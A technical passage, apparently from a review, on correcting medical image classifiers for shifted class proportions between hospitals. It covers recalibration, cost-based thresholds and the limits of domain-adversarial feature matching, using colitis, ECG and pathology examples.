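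Fitting T on labelled target images doesn't correct for the change in class proportions. In the earlier two-class example, the disease falls from 20% of images at the source hospital to 4% at the target, so the classifier's two outputs, 0.80 and 0.05, should fall to 0.40 and 0.009. Changing the temperature moves both outputs towards 0.5 or both away from it, so one rises and the other falls. The best fit to the target hospital's labels is T ≈ 0.82, which gives 0.84 and 0.03. The higher output moves further from 0.40 because the 920 images with the lower output dominate the fit.

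Studies of real images show the same limit. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* reports that a temperature fitted on patients of whom 73.9% had benign nodules didn't carry over without adjustment to a group with 52.2%. Correcting for the new proportions reduced the calibration error, but the classes had also been weighted during training, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from the proportions alone. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a temperature fitted at the source lowered one network's calibration error on a dataset from another country only from 0.400 to 0.350. The equipment and population also differed between the two datasets.

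### Affine scaling with proportion-ratio weights

Affine scaling has the same form as the bias-corrected temperature scaling described in the previous section, with a divisor T and a bias b for each class. To aim it at the target hospital, developers fit T and the biases on held-out source images but weight each image by the proportion ratio of its class, minimising

−Σ r(y_i) × log p(y_i | x_i), summed over all held-out images i.

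The weights give the source images the target hospital's class proportions. In the two-class example, 200 diseased images with a weight of 0.2 count as 40, and 800 healthy images with a weight of 1.2 count as 960. Among images scored 0.80, the weighted counts are 32 diseased and 48 healthy, so the fitted probability is 0.40. The weighted source images can replace target ones because images of each class look the same at both hospitals.

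If the classifier is already calibrated at the source hospital, the fit returns T = 1 and biases equal to log r(y), which is the plain correction. Its advantage shows when the classifier isn't calibrated. The overconfident detector from the previous section gives 0.95 and 0.01 instead of 0.80 and 0.05. Multiplying its outputs by the proportion ratios turns 0.95 into 0.76, far above the true 0.40. Weighted affine scaling finds T = 1.74 and lowers the log odds of disease by 2.10, which recovers 0.40 and 0.009 exactly, without a single target label. (It can do so here because two parameters have only two outputs to fit.)

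Large weights make the fit less reliable. A classifier trained in Kyoto and moved to Istanbul would need a weight of about 4 for severe (Mayo 3) images, but a held-out set of 1,500 Kyoto images contains only about 29 of them. The bias for Mayo 3 would depend on those 29 images, which perhaps come from a handful of patients.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) measured how much the biases help decisions. Their paper, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, is a retitled version of the one discussed in the previous section and uses the same retinal photographs and simulated shifts. They estimated the class proportions by expectation-maximisation and applied the ratios after calibrating, instead of using weights. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over no correction, in percentage points, with 1,000 images set aside for calibration.

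| Calibration before the correction | Healthy eyes fall from 73% to 50% | Healthy eyes rise from 73% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Temperature and a bias per class | 4.65 | 3.6 |

The biases roughly doubled the benefit. But on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling alone did about as well as the version with biases (24.5 and 24.3 points under the most extreme shift, with 7,000 images), so the advantage of adding biases depends on the network and the data. Alexandari and colleagues also note that correcting uncalibrated outputs with estimated ratios sometimes lowers accuracy.

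### Expected cost

Correct probabilities still don't settle what to answer. *Expected cost* is the average harm per image, given a cost c(y, d) for making decision d when the true class is y:

expected cost = Σ p(y) × R(y, d) × c(y, d), summed over all classes y and decisions d,

where R(y, d) is the share of images of class y that receive decision d. The rule that minimises it chooses, for each image, the decision d with the smallest value of Σ c(y, d) × p_target(y | x). Picking the most probable class is the special case in which every error costs the same, as *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) explains.

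With two classes and no cost for correct answers, the rule becomes a threshold. An image should be flagged when its probability of disease exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Suppose the disease in the two-class example is severe colitis, present in 40 of the target hospital's 1,000 images. The table shows the results at that hospital using invented penalties of 1 for a false alarm and 1, 10 or 30 for a miss.

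| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Flagged without correction | Total cost | Flagged after correction | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 80 | 56 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 80 | 128 | 80 | 128 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 960 | 80 | 288 |

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the detector flags no images after correction and misses all 40 severe ones. Once a miss costs more than 1.5 times as much as a false alarm, it flags the 80 suspicious images again, although their corrected probability is only 0.40. When a miss costs 30 times as much, the correction stops the detector from flagging every image in the hospital, because it lowers the probability for the other images from 0.05, which is above the low decision threshold, to 0.009, which is below it.

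The same reasoning applies to the Mayo image that has a 16% chance of being severe in Kyoto. Calling it severe is the better choice if missing severe disease is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. With other penalties, correcting the probabilities may not change the decision. For example, if the penalty for an error is the square of the number of grades it is off by, the best answer for this image is Mayo 2 in both Istanbul and Kyoto.

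*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that with two classes only one number matters, the ratio of the two costs multiplied by the ratio of the two class proportions. If a disease becomes five times rarer and five times more costly to miss, that number stays almost the same. Ferrer also recommends dividing the classifier's expected cost by that of the best fixed answer, such as never flagging anything. A result above 1 means that the hospital would do better without the classifier. In the table's first row, the uncorrected detector scores 56/40, or 1.4. In the last row, it scores exactly 1 and the corrected detector scores 0.30.

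A developer who doesn't choose the costs of errors explicitly still sets them implicitly, for example by choosing a metric. Ferrer points out that using balanced accuracy, another name for macro recall, is equivalent to setting the cost of an error to the inverse of the true class's frequency. Under this metric, misgrading a Mayo 3 image is 7 times as bad as misgrading a Mayo 0 image in Istanbul, and 34 times as bad in Kyoto. There is no obvious medical reason for the two ratios to differ.

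The possible decisions don't have to correspond to the classes. In Ferrer's example, a doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests after a brain scan. An endoscopy system could likewise pass uncertain images to a gastroenterologist, at a fixed cost per image.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

Many developers tune a threshold on source images instead of using the probabilities. With two classes, a hospital can move this threshold to get the same decisions as it would by correcting the probabilities. If a miss is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold on the uncorrected output should rise from 0.091 at the source hospital to 0.375 at the target. If both errors are equally harmful, it should rise from 0.50 to 0.86.

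A threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity stays the same under label-proportion shift, but how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for that threshold to be the right choice depends on prevalence. In the example, a miss must be 4 times as bad when prevalence is 20%, and 24 times as bad when prevalence is 4%. If the relative harm of the two errors stays the same as prevalence changes, the threshold should change.

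A hospital that knows its prevalence only approximately has to allow for a range of thresholds. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a classifier can support good decisions even if it is calibrated only near the threshold, and that uncertainty about the proportions widens the region where calibration matters. If the target prevalence in the example could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and a miss counts 10 times as much as a false alarm, the right threshold on the source scale would lie between 0.55 and 0.22. Calibration errors below 0.22 or above 0.55 would then be harmless, as long as those outputs stay on the correct side of the threshold.

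### A test on thirty imaging tasks

The broadest test of these corrections is *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, by Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues. They trained classifiers for 30 medical imaging tasks and set aside 30% of each dataset to represent the target hospital. They then resampled this data to vary its imbalance ratio from 1 to 10.

Their workflow takes the target proportions as given, refits the outputs with weighted affine scaling, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost. It also calculates the performance measure with the target proportions instead of the source ones. They compared this approach with leaving the outputs unchanged and with temperature scaling.

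- **Calibration.** The calibration error grew as the proportions moved apart, and temperature scaling didn't prevent this. Weighted affine scaling kept the error low over the whole range, even when the team deliberately perturbed the target proportions.
- **Decisions.** The expected cost fell by an average of 25% in relative terms. In the 24 tasks with two classes, thresholds tuned on source data were no longer the best ones once the proportions had changed.
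- **Performance estimates.** F1 scores at the source and at the simulated target differed by as much as 0.46 without recalibration and 0.35 with it.

The remaining gap of 0.35 isn't a failure of the correction, because F1 itself depends on prevalence.

The 25% is an average over tasks and shifts, and a hospital whose proportions are close to the source's should expect less. The shifts also don't cover the class imbalance at some real hospitals. With two classes, an imbalance ratio of 10 leaves the rarer class at 9% of images, whereas severe images make up 1.9% of the Kyoto collection.

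A more serious limit is that Godau and colleagues changed the proportions by resampling images within one dataset, without involving a second hospital. Images of each class therefore kept the same appearance, endoscope or scanner, and graders. The results show that the correction works when its main assumption is true, but not how often it is true.

A journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), again covers 30 tasks and adds the missing first step of estimating the target proportions from data. It reports that these estimates are accurate and reliable, and the workflow uses them without any new labels. This makes the method practical for a hospital that has never counted its grades, but the estimates depend on the same assumption as the correction. If that assumption fails, the estimate and the correction are likely to both be wrong. *Development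 and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), the paper on the RARE25 challenge for detecting early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, cites this workflow among earlier work on prevalence shifts.

### Calibration at real second hospitals

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on real images from sources not used in training. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks, four of them medical. They trained the chest X-ray networks on CheXpert and tested them on 25,000 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another American hospital. They trained the retinal networks on EyePACS, an American dataset, and tested them on Messidor-2 and APTOS. The pathology networks were trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from two others with different staining, and the mammography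 networks were tested on images from different scanners than those used in training.

For single networks, the most dependable calibration came from adding photographs of non-medical textures when fitting the temperature. The added photographs were equal in number to about 10% of the calibration images, and each was labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. This lowered the calibration error at the new sites. Methods designed for shifted data did no better than ordinary methods that used the same photographs. But on the chest, retinal and pathology images, better calibration at the new sites often came with worse calibration at the source.

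One plausible reason is that the texture images make the classifier less confident about everything, which helps at a hospital where it was overconfident and hurts where it was well calibrated. The images give the classifier no information about whether severe disease is rarer or more common at the new site. None of the calibration methods in the study uses the target hospital's proportions, and most never change the predicted class, so they couldn't correct a decision caused by the wrong proportions.

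The study therefore doesn't contradict Godau and colleagues, but it includes differences between hospitals that their simulation leaves out. The pathology task had balanced classes, so adjusting by proportion ratios would correct nothing, yet calibration at the new hospitals still depended on the method. In the chest and retinal tasks, scanners, patients and proportions all changed at once. Nobody has yet reported how weighted affine scaling performs on these pairs of hospitals.

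Networks that started from foundation models, which are pretrained on very large image collections, were better calibrated at the new sites regardless of the other methods used. Averaging the predictions of three networks also improved calibration, particularly when each network was calibrated separately first. With that combination, adding texture images often made calibration worse.

*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tests the proportion correction itself at a real second hospital. It applies a network developed in New York to the electrocardiograms of 45,878 patients in Boston. The network estimates the probability of each of 11 heart conditions and of having at least one of them. The overall probability was close to calibrated, but those for the separate conditions were much too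 high. For example, 1.5% of patients had moderate or worse aortic regurgitation (a leaking heart valve), but the average predicted probability was 37%.

The predictions were about as inflated on the New York test data as in Boston, so the move to Boston didn't cause the inflation. They look like the predictions of a network trained as if half of the patients had each condition. Otabor and colleagues therefore added the log odds of each condition's true prevalence in the training data to the network's log odds. This is the proportion-ratio correction with 50% as the starting point, and it removed most of the error without using any outcomes from Boston.

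The correction adjusted the predictions to New York's proportions rather than Boston's. The two were close for most conditions, but 12.7% of the Boston patients had a high blood velocity across the tricuspid valve, compared with 6.9% of the New York test recordings, so the corrected odds for that condition would still be about half what they should be. Adding a constant also can't fix predictions that are too spread out or too bunched together. The calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread is right and below 1 when predictions are too extreme, was 0.56 for leaking pulmonary valves before and after the correction.

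### When correction does harm

Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for class proportions can do drastic harm when the images' appearance has changed, but they didn't measure that harm. The two-class example gives an idea of its size. Suppose prevalence stays at 20%, but a new endoscope makes healthy tissue look redder, so the detector flags 15% of healthy images instead of 5%. It now outputs 0.80 for 280 of 1,000 images. The Rogan–Gladen formula treats the extra flags as a rise in prevalence, which it estimates at 31%.

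| | Images scored 0.80 | Images scored 0.05 | Diseased images expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 0.57 | 0.056 | 200 |
| Without correction | 0.80 | 0.05 | 260 |
| Corrected for 31% prevalence | 0.88 | 0.085 | 307 |

The flagged images deserve less confidence than before, and the correction gives them more. Doing nothing would have been better.

The opposite mistake is to treat a real change in prevalence as an equipment artefact. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* presents UPA, a method that corrects for a change of scanner by assuming that prevalence is roughly the same at both sites. UPA would help with the redder endoscope, but if the extra flags came from a real increase in disease, it would hide that increase. The developers advise against using it automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown, and the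 same advice makes sense for proportion corrections.

Even without appearance shift, correcting with an inaccurate estimate of class proportions can be worse than not correcting. Correction helps when the error in the estimate is smaller than the shift. Severe images are four times rarer in Kyoto than in LIMUC, so an estimate of their share could be wrong by almost a factor of four in either direction and still improve the probabilities. If the true difference were only 10%, an estimate that was 25% off would make them worse. It is therefore often better not to correct for small shifts.

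Decisions can be less sensitive than probabilities to errors in the estimated prevalence. In the two-class example, with a miss considered 10 times as bad as a false alarm, any estimate between about 0.6% and 32% leads to the same 80 flags. But real classifiers give a range of outputs, and some will always lie near the threshold. For the Mayo image, estimating prevalence from 400 labelled Kyoto images would leave the corrected probability of severe disease anywhere between about 7% and 24%. The hospital could still decide with confidence if it considered a miss more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm, or less than 3 times as bad. Between those ratios, the decision would depend on which images happened to be sampled.

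An estimate of zero for severe disease is the worst case, because the decision rule will then never choose severe disease, however heavily it penalizes a miss.

### What local labels add

With labelled images from the target hospital, developers can use affine scaling without proportion ratios. They fit T and the biases directly to the target labels, so the fit accounts for changes in the scores due to proportions, equipment or grading habits. Otabor and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, the two-class form of affine scaling, fitting it on four fifths of the Boston patients at a time and applying it to the rest. Its advantage over the label-free correction was greatest for conditions whose prevalence differed between the cities. Platt scaling can also correct the slope.

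With four Mayo grades, affine scaling has only four free parameters, T and three biases (a fourth bias would be redundant, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities). But a random sample of 400 images from Kyoto would contain only about eight severe ones, so the bias for Mayo 3 would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 in the odds, even if all eight came from different patients.

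A hospital that tunes and tests a classifier on the same labelled images, such as the same eight severe cases, will get an optimistic result. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* gives these steps for a new site: freeze the network and image processing, divide the patients into a calibration group and a test group, recalibrate and then choose the threshold without looking at the test group, and evaluate once on the test group at the end.

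Some losses remain no matter how many labels are available. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for maintaining medical AI, recalibration works while the model still ranks patients reliably, but it can't repair changes in decision boundaries or in the concepts behind the labels. Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change the AUROC for any single condition. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, AUROC was 0.859 on the New York test data and 0.783 in Boston. Recovering the difference would require changing the network or its inputs.

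## Why making two hospitals' images look alike can fail

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains the network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together. A common approach is to match the features that the network extracts from each hospital's images, so that the hospital can't be identified from them. This can remove the effects of a different endoscope or scanner. But when class proportions differ, the two hospitals' features should differ too, and a network trained to match them places some images of one class among those of another.

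### How matching works

A classifier consists of an encoder, which extracts an image's features, and a final layer, which turns those features into class probabilities. Adversarial matching adds another small network, the discriminator, which predicts from the features whether an image came from the source or the target hospital. Developers train the discriminator to predict the hospital correctly, and they train the encoder to produce features from which the discriminator can't tell the hospitals apart. Training on the source labels at the same time keeps the class predictions accurate.

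*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a method called DANN that does this with one encoder for both hospitals. Training adjusts the encoder and the final layer to minimise

classification loss on source images − λ × discriminator loss,

while the discriminator minimises its own loss. The number λ sets how much the matching counts. Between the encoder and the discriminator sits a gradient reversal layer. It passes the features forward unchanged, but multiplies the training signal that comes back by −1, so each update that improves the discriminator also changes the encoder in a way that makes the discriminator worse. A survey of medical imaging methods, *Deep Learning Approaches for Medical Imaging Under Varying Degrees of Label Availability* (2025), calls this framework frequently used.

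In ADDA, from *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017), developers first train an encoder and final layer on source images. They then keep that encoder fixed and train a second one on target images until the discriminator can't distinguish the two encoders' features. To classify target images, they use the second encoder with the original final layer. According to the survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), DANN's joint training is more prone to vanishing gradients, where the encoder gets almost no signal about how to change.

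Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between two sets of features, needs no discriminator:

MMD² = average similarity of two source images + average similarity of two target images − 2 × average similarity of a source and a target image.

Developers add this distance to the training loss. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) applies it to the last three layers of a network, because later layers are more specific to the task they were trained on, and leaves the first three unchanged. This approach is still used for medical images, for example in *A Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Framework for Medical Image Classification Using RKHS-MMD* (2026).

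### Why perfect matching causes errors

If matching succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution at both hospitals. The final layer uses only the features, so its predictions have the same class proportions, q, at both.

At any hospital, the error rate is at least the total variation distance between the true and the predicted proportions. If 70% of images are healthy and the classifier calls only 50% healthy, for example, at least 20% of its answers must be wrong. Total variation distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the source proportions to q plus the distance from q to the target proportions can't be less than the direct distance. Therefore

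error_source + error_target ≥ TV(p_source, q) + TV(q, p_target) ≥ TV(p_source, p_target).

Okuo and colleagues give the example of a source hospital where 50% of images are diseased and a target hospital where 30% are. Once the images' features are matched, the classifier's error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 0.2. If the classifier makes no mistakes at the source, it will call 50 of every 100 target images diseased, although only 30 are, because matching has given 20 healthy images the features of diseased ones. Correcting the output probabilities afterwards can't fix the errors on these 20 if nothing in their features separates them from the 30 diseased images.

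For Istanbul and Kyoto, the error rates must add up to at least 0.134. This bound understates the problem for severe disease. A network that graded every LIMUC image correctly and had perfectly matched features would label 7.67% of the Kyoto images, about 787, as Mayo 3. Only 197 Kyoto images are severe, so at least three quarters of these labels would be wrong.

The source proportions that matter are those of the images used for matching. If developers balance the four grades in the source images to help with rare grades but leave Kyoto's images as they are, the total variation distance rises from 0.134 to 0.40, making the conflict about three times as large.

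The argument applies to any method that makes the features match, including MMD. It still applies when the method uses separate encoders, as ADDA does, or when it uses a conditional version of DANN, called CDAN or CDANN, in which the discriminator receives the features multiplied by the predicted class probabilities.

### What the bound doesn't show

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related bound for two classes:

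error_source + error_target ≥ ½ × (d_labels − d_features)²,

provided that d_labels is at least as large as d_features. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances between the two hospitals' class proportions and between their features. The Jensen–Shannon distance, like total variation, runs from 0 to 1. With perfect matching, d_features is zero, and the bound for 50:50 against 70:30 is only 0.015, much weaker than the 0.2 from the simple argument. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended the bound to any number of classes, which gives 0.011 for the colitis pair. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, proved the two-class case of the simple argument for a classifier with no source errors.

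Zhao and colleagues' formula also covers imperfect matching, as does the simple argument if one subtracts the total variation distance between the features from the distance between the proportions. Therefore, if matching leaves a distance of 0.134 between the Istanbul and Kyoto features, perfect grading could in principle be possible at both hospitals.

A lower bound also doesn't prove that matching fails in practice. The ResNet18 tested on LIMUC in an earlier section gets 21% of LIMUC images wrong, which satisfies the 0.134 bound even if it makes no errors in Kyoto. Okuo and colleagues' LIMUC-trained network got 73% of Kyoto images wrong without adaptation, so matching could cause some new errors and still be a large improvement.

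Actual errors can also be much higher than the bound. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which half the images at each hospital are diseased, so the bound is zero. Source images have values between −1 and 0, and the upper half are diseased. Target images have values between 1 and 2, and the lower half are diseased. Adding 1 to the source values and subtracting 1 from the target values makes the two distributions identical, but every value labeled diseased at one hospital is then labeled healthy at the other. For each value, any classifier is wrong at exactly one hospital, so its two error rates add up to 1. Matching can therefore pair the wrong classes even when the class proportions are equal.

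### Experiments with equal and unequal proportions

The clearest demonstration, by Wu and colleagues, uses two classes of artificial data points, split 50:50 at the source and 10:90 at the target. The total variation distance between these proportions is 0.4, so a classifier with perfectly matched features and no source errors could be at most 60% accurate at the target. DANN reached 59.1%, compared with 89.4% for a network without adaptation. When both classes were equally common at the target too, DANN was more than 99% accurate.

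Okuo and colleagues ran a similar comparison with images of digits. They trained a network on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and used ADDA to adapt it to handwritten digits (MNIST). The source always had equal numbers of each digit. The target had either equal numbers or proportions that rose from 1.8% for the rarest digit to 18.2% for the most common, a total variation distance of 0.227 from the source.

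| Macro F1 on MNIST | Equal proportions | Unequal proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SVHN only | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| After ADDA | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gain | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Okuo and colleagues give no error bars, but *Semi-Supervised Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2021) lists an accuracy of 76.0% for ADDA on the same pair of datasets, plus or minus 1.8 points. If their scores vary by a similar amount, the gain of 0.03 could be mostly chance, but the difference between the two gains is probably real. Macro F1 changes with class proportions, which may be why the unadapted network's score fell by 0.03. ADDA's fell by 0.16, so the choice of metric probably explains only a small part of the difference.

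These are digits, not medical images, and the mismatch is larger than that between Istanbul and Kyoto. On the colitis images, ADDA raised macro F1 in both directions despite the unequal proportions, although other methods did much better (next section).

Mismatched proportions can also make a network worse as training continues. When Zhao and colleagues applied DANN to pairs of digit datasets, accuracy on the target images rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source images kept improving. The datasets also differ in appearance, so this result alone doesn't show that proportions caused the decline. Tachet des Combes and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they saw the same decline on digits with unequal proportions, but accuracy kept rising when they weighted the source images to match the target's proportions.

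### Weighting source images before matching

This weighting relies on an assumption that Tachet des Combes and colleagues call generalised label shift. Images of the same class may look different at the two hospitals, as long as some encoder gives them the same distribution of features:

p_source(z | y) = p_target(z | y) for every class y, where z stands for the features.

An encoder that ignores the colour cast of each hospital's endoscope might produce features that have the same distribution within each class at both hospitals, even though the images themselves don't. The target's features should then match the source's once each source image is weighted by its class's proportion in the target divided by that class's proportion in the source. If the source is 50:50 healthy to diseased and the target is 70:30, healthy source images get a weight of 1.4 and diseased ones 0.6. The weighted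 source is then also 70:30, so matching the features no longer forces any errors.

The method estimates the ratios with black box shift estimation and updates them after every pass through the data, averaging each new estimate with the previous one. The estimate is correct only if the features of each class already match between hospitals, but the weights are meant to produce that match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that the weights moved towards the true ratios during training but didn't reach them.

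They tested the method on digits, on Visda (computer-generated images as the source and real photographs as the target) and on Office-Home (pictures of objects in different styles). In the "unequal" versions, they removed 70% of the source images from half of the classes, which shifts the class proportions by a total variation distance of about 0.27 if the classes were equal in size before. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

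| Dataset | No adaptation | DANN | DANN with estimated ratios | DANN with true ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, unequal | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| Visda, original | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| Visda, unequal | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home, unequal | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

Unequal proportions removed much of DANN's benefit, and weighting restored most of it. On the unequal digits, almost all of the gain came from weighting the images in the matching step; weighting only the classification loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%. Weighted DANN also beat unweighted DANN in all of another 100 tasks, made from digit datasets by dropping images of some classes. The gain averaged 6.6 percentage points and was larger when the mismatch was larger. For CDAN, weighting helped in 94 of the 100 tasks, by an average of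 2.3 points.

Ordinary DANN still did at least slightly better than no adaptation on every dataset in the table, so a moderate mismatch doesn't necessarily make matching harmful. But each score is the best its network reached at any point in training, as measured with target labels, and a hospital without labels couldn't identify that point.

### Relaxed matching

Wu and colleagues loosen the matching requirement instead of estimating the ratios. The target features can be denser than the source features in any region, but only up to a limit:

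p_target(z) / p_source(z) ≤ 1 + β for all features z.

With β = 0, the method is exact matching. One version sorts each batch of source images by the discriminator's output and compares the target images only with the source images that look most like them. With β = 1, this version uses half of the batch.

To allow perfect classification when the classes separate cleanly, 1 + β must be at least as large as the largest proportion ratio. For a network trained in Istanbul and used in Kyoto, the largest ratio is 1.22 (for Mayo 2), so β must be at least 0.22. In the opposite direction, Mayo 3 is four times as common at the target, so β must be at least 3. A limit this loose rules out very little. Because 65% of Kyoto's images are healthy, every Istanbul image could take on the features of a healthy Kyoto image without exceeding the limit.

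Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a network can satisfy the relaxed requirement and still predict badly. Their guarantee of good performance also assumes that each cluster of target images overlaps with source images of the same class. That assumption is doubtful for the colitis pair, whose features were completely separate in Okuo and colleagues' plot.

On the artificial data with a 10:90 target, relaxed matching reached 99.9% at best, but one version with β = 2 averaged 66.4%, with a spread of 41 points between runs. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on MNIST and USPS, another dataset of handwritten digits. The source always had all ten digits in equal numbers. The last column gives the lowest and highest results among six versions of relaxed matching.

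| Source and target | Digits at the target | No adaptation | DANN | Relaxed matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | All ten | 66.7 | 78.5 | 72.3–82.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 only | 74.3 | 50.0 | 71.6–81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 only | 59.5 | 28.2 | 48.7–67.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | All ten | 49.4 | 81.9 | 58.5–78.8 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 only | 69.4 | 57.6 | 68.2–86.6 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 only | 30.3 | 37.1 | 34.7–45.4 |

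With half of the digits missing, DANN did worse than no adaptation in three of four cases. The best relaxed version always did better than both, but the worst one did worse than no adaptation in three of the four. The best value of β varied from case to case, and a hospital would need target labels to find it.

### Resampling and re-weighting

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target data, drawn from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The target's class proportions ranged from unchanged to extreme. If two classes start out equally common, the most severe setting puts more than 90% of target examples in one class about 60% of the time. In this setting, all but one of the methods, including some that don't match features, tended to do worse on image data than a network without adaptation.

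Their remedy works with almost any adaptation method:

1. Balance the source data so that every class is equally common.
2. Before each pass through the data, predict the classes of the target images and resample these images so that the predicted classes are equally common too.
3. Run the adaptation method on the two balanced sets.
4. After training, estimate the target's true proportions and re-weight the classifier's outputs accordingly.

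If the predicted classes are right, the two hospitals' images have the same class proportions during matching, and the last step restores the target hospital's own proportions. This method often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class proportions had shifted a lot. When they hadn't changed, it made a difference of less than 0.5 points.

The weighted versions of DANN and CDANN did worse in Garg and colleagues' tests than in Tachet des Combes and colleagues', and often did worse than no adaptation under severe shifts. One possible reason is that Garg and colleagues used only source data, not target labels, to decide when to stop training. They also cite evidence that weighting examples has little effect on very large networks after many passes through the data, whereas resampling can still help.

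One of the 14 datasets, Camelyon, comes from real hospitals. It contains microscope images of lymph node tissue with or without tumour. The source images came from three hospitals, and the targets were other images from those three plus images from two more. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all sizes of shift in class proportions.

| Method | No correction | Re-weighting only | Resampling only | Both |
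|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.0 | 77.9 | – | – |
| DANN | 86.7 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| CDANN | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Updated normalisation | 85.7 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 89.3 |

Matching raised accuracy by almost 10 points even though the class proportions differed, and correcting for the proportions added only about 2 more, so differences in staining and scanning were probably the bigger problem. DANN with ratio weights scored 85.9%, slightly less than ordinary DANN. The best result came from a much simpler method, which only recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its features. The table doesn't show whether matching became harmful at the extremes, because it averages over mild and severe shifts.

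Results were different for hospital records used to predict whether patients would be readmitted. DANN lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 56.4%. Using both corrections raised it to 59.2%, but re-weighting the original classifier without matching gave almost the same accuracy, 59.0%.

The corrections can also reduce accuracy. On satellite images, DANN alone reduced it from 69.0% to 60.1%, and adding both corrections reduced it to 54.5%. Resampling depends on the network's predicted classes, so it can repeat the network's mistakes. This could easily happen with colitis, because the LIMUC-trained network grades Kyoto's images too high. Many of the images it labelled as Mayo 3 would be milder, and balancing the predicted grades would show them to the network repeatedly.

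### Recent tests on medical images

Pathology studies from 2025 and 2026 report problems with simple matching, but don't necessarily trace them to class proportions. *HASD* (2025) presents a method for whole microscope slides that is meant to handle differences between centres in both appearance and label prevalence. It outperformed conventional adaptation by 4.1% at grading HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, and by 3.9% at predicting survival, but these figures don't show how much of the gain came from handling prevalence. In *DARE* (2026), matching with DANN, whether on small patches or whole slides, left the disease subtypes poorly separated at the target. The paper attributes the drop in performance between institutions mainly to differences in scanners, staining and tissue preparation.

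*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) examines how much adaptation still helps when developers have no target labels for choosing a network. In one comparison where networks were chosen using target labels, a network without adaptation scored 60.7 and one trained on target labels scored 74.4. Matching with MMD, DANN and CDAN gave 63.3, 63.8 and 65.4, so the best of these closed only about a third of the gap. When developers chose by performance on source images instead, the three scores fell to 61.1, 62.0 and 62.5, and the unadapted network's fell to 57.9. With another label-free way of choosing, MMD scored 56.0, slightly below the unadapted network's 56.6.

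Choosing a model without labels from the target hospital is especially risky when class proportions differ, because a network trained to match the two hospitals' images can become less accurate at the target hospital while its accuracy at the source hospital is still rising. In RLSbench, using source accuracy to decide when to stop training lowered target accuracy by about 2 percentage points on image data, and the loss grew with the shift in proportions.

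## Retraining with class proportions, patient diagnoses or a few labelled images

Matching two hospitals' features ignores which grade each target image belongs to, so it can easily pair the wrong grades. The target hospital can usually supply some of that information without grading its whole archive. It may know roughly how common each grade is, it has a diagnosis on record for each patient, and its doctors could grade a few dozen images. Researchers have developed retraining methods that use each kind of information and tested them on the Istanbul and Kyoto colitis images.

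### Pseudo-labels that respect the proportions

Okuo and colleagues use the target hospital's class proportions. Their method gives every unlabelled target image a provisional grade, called a pseudo-label, and makes the number of images in each grade match the known proportions. It has six steps:

1. Train a network on the labelled source images.
2. Average the features of the source images in each grade. This average is the grade's centroid.
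3. Extract the features of every target image and calculate its squared distance to each centroid.
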